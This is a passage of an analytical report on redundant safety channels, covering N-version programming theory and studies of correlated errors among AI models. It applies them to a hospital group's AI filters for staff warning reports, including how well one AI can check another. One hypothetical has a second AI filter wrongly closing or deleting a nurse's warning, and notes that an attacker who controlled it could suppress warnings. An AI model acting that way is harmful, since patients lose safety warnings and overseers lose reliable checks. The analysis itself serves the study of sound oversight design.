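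Others have explained the decision differently. The presidential commission emphasized pressure to launch on schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to accept the risk, and that the managers were following its rules for judging engineering evidence. Sagan objected that this didn't explain why nobody pressed for more data or for waiting until the warmer afternoon. He argued that they trusted the backup. The managers' recollections fit his account, but we can't tell from one decision what they would have done if the joint had had only one ring.

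The aviation industry was similarly confident in redundancy before the volcanic ash incident. Downer recounts that it considered the failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault.

In *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, a reply to Sagan, Carroll (2004) argued that the most important effect of redundancy is that it makes people feel safe. He recommended examining both why designers add a backup and how people reason when they then operate the system. The designers of the booster joint added the second ring in case the first leaked. The night before the launch, managers treated the second ring as a reason to fly in weather that threatened the first.

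### Simulating a guard force

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) put all three of Sagan's mechanisms into a computer simulation. The simulated managers need ten guards but have eight, and they keep hiring as long as security seems too low. Without any of the mechanisms, the hiring closes the gap.

With infiltrators added, the system backfires. The managers can properly supervise only ten guards, so infiltration becomes more likely once the force exceeds ten. Security rises at first but falls before it reaches the target. The managers respond by hiring more guards, which makes infiltration worse, and they stop only when the budget runs out. Ghaffarzadegan proposes expanding supervision along with the guard force.

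In the simulation, shirking alone made the system inefficient but did not make it backfire, although it worsened the effect of infiltration. This result depends on the assumed curve, in which each guard's effectiveness falls to 70% when the force is 1.2 times its normal size, to 60% at 1.5 times and to 55% at double, and never falls further. A plant that needs ten guards and employs twelve therefore gets the work of only 8.4, and it has to employ about seventeen to get the work of ten. The simulated managers get past this loss because they keep hiring. Ghaffarzadegan notes that other curves give the same overall pattern if effectiveness levels off above zero, but on Sagan's curve it reaches zero at six guards.

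Overcompensation did not cause the system to backfire either. The managers opened more facilities when security seemed to improve, but they also used the facilities less when it seemed to worsen, which partly offset the damage from infiltration. Over a longer period, however, the growth in facilities used up the safety margin, and infiltration eventually reduced security even when the attackers started out weak. The simulation therefore supported the claims that common-mode error causes backfire and that shirking creates waste that makes infiltration worse, but not the claim that overcompensation causes backfire on its own. It used no data on real guards, so it shows only what follows from its assumptions.

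### When another warning channel does harm

Sagan's article is about guards, so applying it to messages extends it. According to Ghaffarzadegan, George Apostolakis, another of Sagan's critics, doubted whether extra guards count as redundancy at all, because one guard can't necessarily do the job alone. Extra warning channels fit the term better, since a single channel can deliver a warning by itself.

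Under an any-channel rule, each added channel multiplies the joint miss rate by the share of the remaining misses that it misses too, and that share can't be more than 100%. If the existing channels perform as before, an added channel therefore can't increase the number of lost warnings, however closely its errors match theirs. A second copy of the hospital group's AI system that makes exactly the same mistakes is useless and wastes money, but the group still loses one warning a week, as it did before. Correlated errors can make a channel useless but can't make it harmful. (An all-channel rule is different, because there each new channel is another chance to lose the warning.)

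A new channel can do harm only by making something else worse. It might disable another channel, change how people behave, or send the safety team more alarms than it can read.

The first case most resembles the exploding engine. Suppose the hospital group lets its second AI system close reports that it takes for duplicates. If it wrongly closes a nurse's report about a faulty pump, the report disappears even though the first system flagged it. An independent second system recovers 0.9 warnings a week that the first one missed. If it also closes one in ten of the nine warnings the first system caught, it loses as many as it recovers. A system that can delete messages also resembles the infiltrator, since an attacker who gains control of it can suppress warnings from every source. The group can avoid both problems by letting the second system flag messages but not close or delete them.

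Shirking is a risk among the people around the filters, including the staff who maintain them and a nurse who might not phone because two systems have already read her report. If the two channels are human readers who err independently, the pair does worse than one careful reader who misses 10% of warnings only if each misses more than 32%. If each reader also misses half of what the other misses, that threshold falls to 20%. Shared errors alone don't make a pair worse than one equally careful reader, but they leave less room for careless reading.

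Norman adds a related danger: dedicated workers defeat safeguards that get in the way of their work. People prop open locked doors and write down difficult passwords. A nurse who has to file each report in two systems could start writing "see other form" in one of them, and the hospital group would then have only one working channel, though officially it had two.

Extra alarms can do harm even if everyone works as hard as before. Suppose a safety team has time to read 120 messages a week. With one AI system, it receives about 109, including nine real warnings on average, and reads them all. With two independent systems under an any-channel rule, it receives about 209, including 9.9 real warnings on average. If the team picks 120 of these at random, it finds fewer than six of the real warnings on average. Ranking the messages well would recover some of the loss.

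Overcompensation would probably mean sending more warnings through the filters. Suppose two AI systems have a joint miss rate of 5%, so the hospital group now loses half a warning a week instead of one. Encouraged by this, the managers close the staffed telephone line, which had been bringing in another ten warnings a week without losing any, and send those reports through the filters too. The filters now handle twenty warnings a week and lose one, as many as the group lost before it bought the second system. If the line had brought in more than ten, the group would now lose more warnings than it did with one filter.

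Ghaffarzadegan's simulated managers cut back when they saw security getting worse. The hospital group's managers can't see the warnings they lose, and they have closed the telephone line, which was the easiest way for a nurse to tell them about a lost warning.

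## The case for channels that differ in kind

Landau and Sagan disagreed about what happens when an organization adds channels. Engineers who design control systems for reactors and aircraft came to think that how channels differ matters more than how many there are.

Identical copies of a program share its mistakes, so in the late 1970s researchers began having separate teams write different programs for the same job, hoping the programs would fail independently. By the mid-1980s there was a mathematical reason to doubt that they would, which also applies to message filters.

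### Items that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programs can fail together even if their authors never speak to each other. They imagined all the programmers who might write a program for a given job. The difficulty of an input, θ, is the share of those programmers whose program would get it wrong. Two programmers picked at random both get it wrong with probability θ × θ. The chance that both programs fail on the next input is the average of θ² over all inputs, counting common inputs more heavily than rare ones:

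joint miss rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared average is the chance that two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance added to it measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another, and it can't be negative. Separately written programs therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, unless every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty was unlikely in most applications.

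They illustrated the point with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another, 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6², or 26%. Neither coin affects the other, but a tail on one is evidence that the 60% condition holds, which makes a tail on the other more likely. Similarly, one program's failure is evidence that the input was hard.

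The gap can be much larger than one percentage point. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case where a typical program fails on two inputs in 10,000 and a few inputs defeat up to 10% of programmers. Taking the majority answer of five programs cut the failure rate about a hundredfold, but would have cut it more than 100,000-fold if the programs had failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen programs instead of the five needed under independence. Eckhardt and Lee invented the spread of difficulty because almost no data existed, so the case shows how large the error could be but doesn't establish its usual size.

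### Familiar and novel warnings

The range of filters the hospital group might buy or train corresponds to Eckhardt and Lee's programmers. Suppose 90% of real warnings are familiar, such as a wrong dose of a common drug described in the usual words. The other 10% are novel, such as a fault in a new device that no earlier report mentions. The group's AI system, layer A, misses 2% of the familiar warnings and 82% of the novel ones. Its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82, or 10%, as before.

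The group now adds a filter from another company, which happens to have the same strengths and weaknesses. Under an any-channel rule, the joint miss rate is

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8%

The group still loses about 35 warnings a year, compared with 52 before and about five if the layers were independent. Nearly all of the 35 are novel. Only one warning in ten is novel, but novel warnings make up 82% of those that layer A misses, so most of the warnings left for the second filter are the kind it is bad at catching.

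Adding more filters of this kind lowers the joint miss rate slowly. The group would need twelve to bring it below 1%, and would have to read the false alarms from all twelve. A majority rule works even worse. Three such filters lose 9.3% of warnings and five lose 9.6%, because most of the filters miss a typical novel warning, and adding voters makes them more likely to outvote the rest. Eckhardt and Lee noted the same effect for any input that more than half of programmers get wrong.

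These figures depend on all novel warnings being equally hard. Some will be harder than others, and the two filters will tend to fail together on those, so the real joint miss rate would probably be above 6.8%.

### Layers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the programs all came from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each program come from a different one, for example because the teams used different design methods. Each input then has two difficulties, θ<sub>A</sub> for programs built one way and θ<sub>B</sub> for programs built the other:

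joint miss rate = average of (θ<sub>A</sub> × θ<sub>B</sub>) = (average of θ<sub>A</sub>) × (average of θ<sub>B</sub>) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, which happens when B tends to do well on the inputs that are hard for A. The pair then performs better than it would if the two layers failed independently. The table shows how layer A performs with four possible partners.

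| Second layer | Familiar warnings missed | Novel warnings missed | All warnings missed | Joint miss rate with layer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same profile as A | 2% | 82% | 10% | 6.8% |
| Equally good at both kinds | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Very good at novel warnings | 11% | 1% | 10% | 0.28% |
| Poor overall, fair at novel warnings | 50% | 20% | 47% | 2.5% |

The top three partners have the same overall miss rate, but the hospital group would lose about 35 warnings a year with a partner like layer A and one or two with the partner that is very good at novel warnings. Even the filter in the bottom row, which misses nearly half of all warnings, is a much better partner than a second filter like A. The bottom-row filter might be a tool that flags any message unlike those the group has received before. Nobody would buy it as the only filter, and it could raise many false alarms.

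A different profile can make up for only so much poor performance, though. A filter that misses 90% of familiar and 70% of novel warnings is better than layer A at novel ones, but together they lose 7.4% of warnings, more than two filters like A would. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, likewise caution against choosing a design method just because it is different. They also point out that under majority voting, using different methods can make a system worse even when the methods are equally good on average.

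Littlewood and Miller's theory favours spreading channels over as many methods as possible when any one channel is enough and the methods are equally good. Five channels built by three methods should be split two, two and one rather than three, one and one. The theory doesn't give the size of the benefit in a particular case. Littlewood and colleagues also saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. The covariance was positive in data from an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, and negative in a rather contrived experiment with planted errors.

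### Where shared weaknesses come from

Buying from another company doesn't guarantee a different profile. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) surveyed experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same job. The main cause of shared faults was the specification, the written description of what the program should do. In one experiment on reactor shutdown, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults, and 10 of the 18 that survived testing. The choice of programming language had little effect on how many faults the programs shared.

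For the hospital group, the specification is its definition of a warning. If the group tells two suppliers to look for events that harmed a patient, both filters may drop a report of a pump that would have delivered a fatal dose if a nurse hadn't stopped it. The suppliers could use entirely different technology and still make this mistake.

Filters can also miss the same reports because of how they combine clues, an effect Bishop describes in reactor programs. Suppose two filters each flag a report if they find any one of several danger signs. Overlooking one sign then causes a miss only when the report has no other sign. Both filters are therefore more likely to miss these single-sign reports, even if they overlook signs for unrelated reasons. If one report in five has only one sign, both filters miss the same report five times as often as they would if their misses were independent.

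Some pairs of faults never make two programs fail together. In a follow-up to an experiment with teams in England, Norway and Finland, researchers switched on individual faults and measured how often each pair caused both programs to fail. Some pairs did so far more often than chance would predict, and others far less. In the pairs with the fewest joint failures, one program's fault could only produce a wrong "1" and the other's only a wrong "0", so at least one program was always right. The hospital group could deliberately choose filters that fail in opposite ways. If one filter treats an attachment it can't open as urgent and the other treats it as empty, the pair never loses a warning because of an unreadable attachment.

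### A complex channel and a simple one

To use Littlewood and Miller's formula, an engineer has to know which inputs each program is likely to fail on, and usually nobody knows this. Measuring the joint failure rate directly is slow if failures are rare. According to Littlewood and colleagues, it takes about 4,600 consecutive successes to show with 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. At ten real warnings a week, the hospital group would need almost nine years to collect that many.

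The designers of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, partly avoided this problem by using two different kinds of channel. The primary protection system runs on computers and has about 100,000 lines of code. The secondary system is hardwired, does much less and doesn't depend on software. Either can shut down the reactor without the other, which is an any-channel rule. A minister described this arrangement to an MP who had asked whether it was safe to rely solely on computers, according to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, has since seen "strong potential" in a similar hardwired system for a small Rolls-Royce reactor.

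Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out what an assessor can claim for such a pair. The complex channel will certainly fail sometimes, so the assessor estimates how often. The simple channel may be "possibly perfect", meaning that it may have no fault that could ever cause a critical failure. For this channel, the assessor estimates the probability that it has such a fault. Littlewood and Rushby then showed that

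chance that both fail ≤ (chance that the complex channel fails) × (chance that the simple channel is imperfect)

The two channels can fail together only if the complex one fails on a given demand and the simple one is imperfect. Multiplying these two chances is valid because perfection is a property of the whole design, the same on every demand. A failure of the complex channel suggests that the demand was hard, but a perfect channel handles hard demands too, so the failure doesn't change the chance that the simple channel is perfect. The same reasoning doesn't work for two fallible channels, because a hard demand makes both more likely to fail. Littlewood and Rushby also assumed that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. This is very pessimistic, so the product is an upper limit on the chance that both fail.

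If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the simple one is imperfect, both fail on at most one demand in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby add an allowance for common causes, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. They suggest an allowance of one in 100,000, which brings the total to about two in 100,000. Much better channels could reduce the first figure to one in 100 million, but the allowance would keep the total at about one in 100,000. The claim that the simple channel is perfect is also hard to maintain, because a single failure in the final tests disproves it and the engineers must then replace the channel.

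### A fixed rule beside an AI filter

The hospital group could copy this design by adding a short rule to its AI system that always forwards a report if staff have marked it as involving death or severe harm. A programmer can check a rule this short line by line. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the rule contains a mistake, and that the AI system misses 10% of the reports the rule covers. Together, they would then lose at most 0.1% of those reports on average. The risk is uneven, though, because a faulty rule could drop the same sort of report every week until somebody noticed.

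The rule also needs its own route to the safety team. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby recount that two computers managed the fuel, and the one rated healthier was in charge. It gave the right commands, but a fault stopped them from reaching the pumps. A simpler device independently monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and investigators recommended that the simple device always be able to trigger the warning. The hospital group would make the same mistake if it let the AI system overrule the fixed rule.

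The analogy with Sizewell B fails mainly because few warnings can be defined by a rule. Engineers can express many dangerous reactor conditions as temperatures, pressures and flow rates, but no comparable measurement identifies a worrying letter. Suppose the hospital group's rule covers a third of familiar warnings and no novel ones, which makes three of the ten real warnings in an average week. Layer A already catches 98% of those three, so adding the rule reduces the share of warnings lost only from 10% to 9.4%. People can write rules only for dangers they already know about, and the AI system is likely to handle most of those well.

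A broader rule, such as forwarding every report that mentions a pump, would catch the nurse's report of a wrong dose, but also every note that a pump needs a new battery. A narrow rule may also depend on the same information as the AI system. If a ward records a dangerous fault as "low harm", the rule won't apply and the AI system may also score the report low.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, reach a similar conclusion about AI in general. Engineers can establish that a safeguard containing no AI is reliable, but such safeguards are crude. Their later paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), notes that for many tasks people now give to language models, it is hard to specify what a correct answer is. Checking the output will probably require more AI, which they say should be diverse and demonstrably more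 reliable than the system it checks. But a second AI filter cannot be perfect. Some warnings may be hard for both filters, and Bloomfield and Rushby thought it infeasible to establish that two AI components fail independently. A fixed rule is therefore worth having for the few kinds of report the group can define exactly. For the rest, the group has to find out how often its fallible layers miss the same warnings.

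### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who specializes in system safety, would rather spend the money on safer design than on another channel. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, rank redundancy and protection systems "among the least effective and the most costly approaches to designing for safety". They prefer to remove a hazard altogether, or to simplify a system and make its parts less dependent on one another. For example, giving connectors different colours and shapes keeps people from joining the wrong wires. For the hospital group, this might mean buying pumps that block dangerous doses, so that staff would need fewer warnings and fewer could be lost.

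Dulac and colleagues argue that redundancy protects against parts that fail at random, but that many accidents have other causes. A Lockheed L-1011 flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the O-rings off every engine's oil plugs. Accidents can also happen when no part fails. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost because its software misinterpreted a signal caused by the legs opening as a landing and shut off the engines too early. The software worked as its designers had intended, and a second program written to the same requirements would presumably have shut off the engines too.

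These examples weigh against adding more channels of the same kind, but they support making channels different. Littlewood and Rushby agree that dangerous faults often lie in the requirements, so they recommend that a monitor check the safety of the whole system, such as whether each tank has enough fuel, rather than whether one component meets its specification. Similarly, the pharmacist who watches for jumps in antidote orders can still notice that patients are being poisoned, even if both AI systems work from a bad definition of a warning.

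People also have to know about a hazard before they can remove it. A dose limit on a pump prevents the overdoses its designers foresaw, but the group may learn of an unforeseen fault only from a nurse's report. Although safer pumps and better warning channels would compete for the same budget, neither fully replaces the other.

Littlewood and colleagues found that in every controlled experiment they knew of, systems with several different programs were more reliable on average than single programs. In one, adding a second program prevented about 70% of the failures that the first would have caused alone. The evidence on cost is less clear. Testing finds frequent faults early and rare ones slowly, so making one program as reliable as a pair can cost more than writing a second. But Boeing decided against using different programs on its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted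 the communication between software and system engineers that helps them find mistakes in the requirements.

Littlewood and colleagues accept that, on a limited budget, one better program might outperform two different ones. They think this concern is weakest when a project can only combine existing products. A hospital group choosing among commercial filters is in roughly that position, since it can choose which two to combine but has little control over the quality of each.

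## Whether different AI models miss the same warnings

Before buying two filters from different companies, the hospital group would want to know how often both will miss the same warning. Most of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as writing programs, answering exam questions and judging text, and the oldest evidence is about people.

### Twenty-seven programs, one million inputs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million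 inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program they trusted.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a post on a software engineering blog. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

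About half of the faults involved more than one program. One part of the task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for only one of these. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Every shared fault turned up at both universities, one in Virginia and one in California, so copying between classmates can't explain them.

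Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of combining separately written programs, rejected the result, as did several of his former students. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked casually, that 200 test cases were too few, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The UCLA study that supposedly contradicted them had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make programs fail on the same input. Their best evidence was a NASA experiment with 20 programs, whose methods closely resembled the critics' own. The group that analysed it, which included one of the critics, also found that the failures were not independent.

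Knight and Leveson found that extra programs still helped. A single program failed on 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, while three programs voting by majority failed on 4 in 100,000, about one-seventeenth as often. Three independent programs with the same individual failure rates, voting the same way, would have failed on about one in a million.

### The same task for AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI systems that write software. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 test cases. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since replaced by newer models.

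Of the 48 programs, 27 made no mistakes on a million inputs. Two or more of the other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of these shared failures came from one geometrical shortcut. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many of them calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle will contain them.

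Programs from different agent systems made this mistake in all three languages. Ron and colleagues compared every pair of faulty programs. Of the pairs from the same agent system, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs. Using different systems lowered that share only to 55% (87 of 158).

Ron and colleagues nevertheless consider the experiment strong evidence for using several agents. They tried all 17,296 possible teams of three, and majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and any two working programs could outvote it. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake, and the worst teams still failed on 419 inputs, presumably because at least two of their members had taken the same shortcut.

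### Wrong on the same questions

A faulty program gives the same wrong answer whenever its fault comes into play. Reading a nurse's report is a less rigid task, and answering exam questions is somewhat closer to it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers to each question would give 33%.

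The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to filters. It doesn't measure how often both models are wrong, and two filters that both miss a warning always agree, because there is only one way to miss it. A more relevant finding is that pairs of accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than pairs of weak ones, even when the two accurate models came from different companies and had different designs.

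Models from different companies can also be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra-X-V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two, so a customer who bought both as independent checks would have had almost no way of knowing how similar they were.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so raw agreement makes accurate models look more alike than they are. Goel and colleagues therefore measured agreement beyond chance. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group that came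 from different developers. Mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Most of these models are now at least two years old, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers to a prompt. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. *FinGREAT* (2026) tested still newer models on classifying 483 financial passages. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra each got 35 wrong, including 27 that both got wrong. Two models with independent errors would have had two or three in common.

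Some of this overlap may come from the tests themselves. If a passage is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong, two excellent models will both be marked wrong. As models improve, such items probably make up a larger share of their remaining errors, which would make the best models look especially alike. *FinGREAT* couldn't distinguish ambiguous passages from real shared weaknesses, and the same doubt applies to any test with a few bad items.

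### From correlation to lost warnings

Error correlation measures how much two filters' errors overlap. It is 0 if they overlap only as much as chance predicts and 1 if the filters always err on the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured it for nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people.

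The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and it was only slightly lower for models from different families than for models from the same family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Rewording the instructions had almost no effect, but asking the models to reason step by step raised the average to 0.46.

If two filters each miss a share *m* of real warnings and their misses have correlation *r*, then

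joint miss rate = m² + r × m(1 − m)

The first term is the joint miss rate if the filters were independent, and the second is the increase due to correlation. With filters that each miss 10% and a correlation of 0.39, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09, or 4.5%. The second filter therefore cuts misses by roughly half, while an independent one would cut them by 90%. The table shows the results for several correlations, using the hospital group's 520 real warnings a year.

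| Error correlation | Source of the figure | Joint miss rate | Warnings lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent filters | 1.0% | 5 |
| 0.39 | Nine models, Kohli | 4.5% | 23 |
| 0.56 | Three newer models, Hossain and colleagues | 6.0% | 31 |
| 0.75 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra, calculated from *FinGREAT* | 7.8% | 40 |
| 1 | Identical filters | 10% | 52 |

In the earlier example of familiar and novel warnings, the two similar filters together missed 6.8%. Their errors have a correlation of 0.64, so the example now looks fairly realistic.

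The table applies a correlation measured on one task to another, where it may not hold. Kohli's models were wrong about a third of the time, far more often than the hospital group's filters. These studies also count all errors together, but two filters may share misses and false alarms to different degrees. The hospital group needs the correlation among misses alone. A correlation measured over all 10,000 of its weekly messages would mostly reflect false alarms, because only ten of the messages are real warnings.

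*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher correlation, but it doesn't belong in the table because of how the study measured errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about world events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Spiro measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. On this measure, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1, even though neither leaned towards "yes" or "no". Part of the 0.77 therefore reflects how hard the questions were to predict. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", which is better evidence of a common bias.

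### Votes and flags

Kohli summarized the nine models by how many independent votes they were worth. The average of several independent votes becomes steadier as votes are added, but correlated votes tend to go wrong together, so each one adds less. For *k* models with average error correlation *r*, the number of independent votes that would give an equally steady average is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

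With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 9 / 4.12, or 2.2. Adding more such models can't raise the figure above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. The nine models' majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine independent models with the same individual strengths would have reached about 94%.

By the same formula, panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. Kohli estimated this by drawing ten labels for each item at random from the 100 that people had given, so the estimate describes strangers. Two triage nurses with the same training might share more of their mistakes, so the group shouldn't assume its own staff are this independent.

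Effective votes apply to majority decisions, but under an any-channel rule a warning needs only one flag. All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, which would almost never happen if the models were independent. Still, at least one model was right on the other 949, while the majority was right on only 720. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also shows a gap between the two rules. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%.

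A safety team can use a flag from only one model because somebody opens the message and checks it, though this brings extra false alarms. In an exam, by contrast, one right answer among 15 is of little use if nobody knows which one is right.

The miss rates and the correlation determine the joint miss rate exactly for two filters, but not for three or more. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of warnings and every pair has a correlation of 0.39, so any two miss the same warning 4.5% of the time. At one extreme, the third filter misses everything the other two both miss. The group then loses 4.5% of warnings under either an any-channel rule or a majority rule, and the third filter adds no protection. At the other extreme, the third filter catches every warning the other two both miss. An any-channel rule then loses nothing, while a majority rule loses 13.5%, more than one filter would lose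 alone. The formula gives 1.7 effective votes in both cases.

Kim and colleagues ran a simulation that resembles an any-channel rule. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Random ranking would have left about 0.3% of applicants without an interview at any firm, but ranking by language models left around 20% without one. Some of these rejections were justified, because the firms were filling the same job and some applicants were unsuited to it. But applicants whom the models undervalued could not rely on another firm to correct the mistake.

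There is also good evidence that voting can help even when models' errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) had models check statements about products, such as whether a description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. It used seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Mistral Large 3, each with three sets of instructions, for a total of 21 judges. The majority vote was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. Yet the average error correlation was 0.36, close to Kohli's, and the 21 judges amounted to only 2.6 effective votes. Voting can evidently be useful or useless when the correlation is in this range.

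The reference answers are biased towards the panel, though. For 89% of the products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the existing label without human review because the panel agreed with it. If the panel was wrong on one of those products, a single judge that was right would be marked wrong. An expert checked 400 of these products and overturned 12 labels, so the panel's advantage is probably real but smaller than three points. This bias has less effect on the comparison between types of panel. Three models with the same instructions reached 91.8% on average, against 89.9% for one model with three sets of instructions. If the hospital group runs three filters, it would probably do better with three different models than with three prompts for the same one.

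### Choosing a different partner

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) came closer to testing an any-channel rule. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, a model from another company, found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude Opus 4.6 reviewing its own work in a new session.

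The results of Hossain and colleagues seem to favour pairing a leading model with a weaker one. They compared six leading models, which were wrong 11% of the time on average, with five small open models, which were wrong 34% of the time. The average error correlation was 0.44 between two leading models and 0.07 between a leading model and a small one. If the errors were missed warnings, two leading models would both miss about 5.5% of warnings, and a leading model and a small one would both miss about 4.8%.

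But the task was to choose between two answers, so a model that guessed would be right half the time. Low error correlation is useful only if the second filter can also tell a warning from an ordinary message. If a filter flagged messages by tossing a coin, its errors would be uncorrelated with those of any other filter. It would cut a leading model's misses from 11% to 5.5%, as much as a second leading model would, but it would also send about 5,000 ordinary messages a week to the hospital group's safety team.

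A different kind of model could catch some of the warnings that another misses. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) compared a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, with a conventional program for detecting illicit payments. The conventional program caught 57% of the illicit payments. The language model caught 410 that the program had missed, but it also flagged 2,064 legitimate payments that the program had correctly cleared, or about five false alarms for each illicit payment recovered. DWP's message filter already runs at close to that ratio. The test used a selected sample of payments, so the ratio could be much worse across all of a bank's payments.

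The two kinds of system probably worked from different clues. When systems have the same text and task, different designs may not prevent shared mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", another kind of AI judge, on scoring written work. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident mistakes, even when they had more time to reason. Human graders' unwritten conventions may explain part of this overlap, since neither kind of model could learn them from the written criteria.

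In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), five models searched computer logs for signs of an intrusion. They raised 37 different false alarms, only one of which came from more than one model. A majority rule would have removed all 37, while an any-channel rule would have sent them all to an analyst. The study didn't compare the attacks that the models missed, because a model that flags nothing leaves little to compare. If misses overlap more than false alarms do, adding models under an any-channel rule will add false alarms much faster than it recovers missed warnings.

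### Shared dispositions

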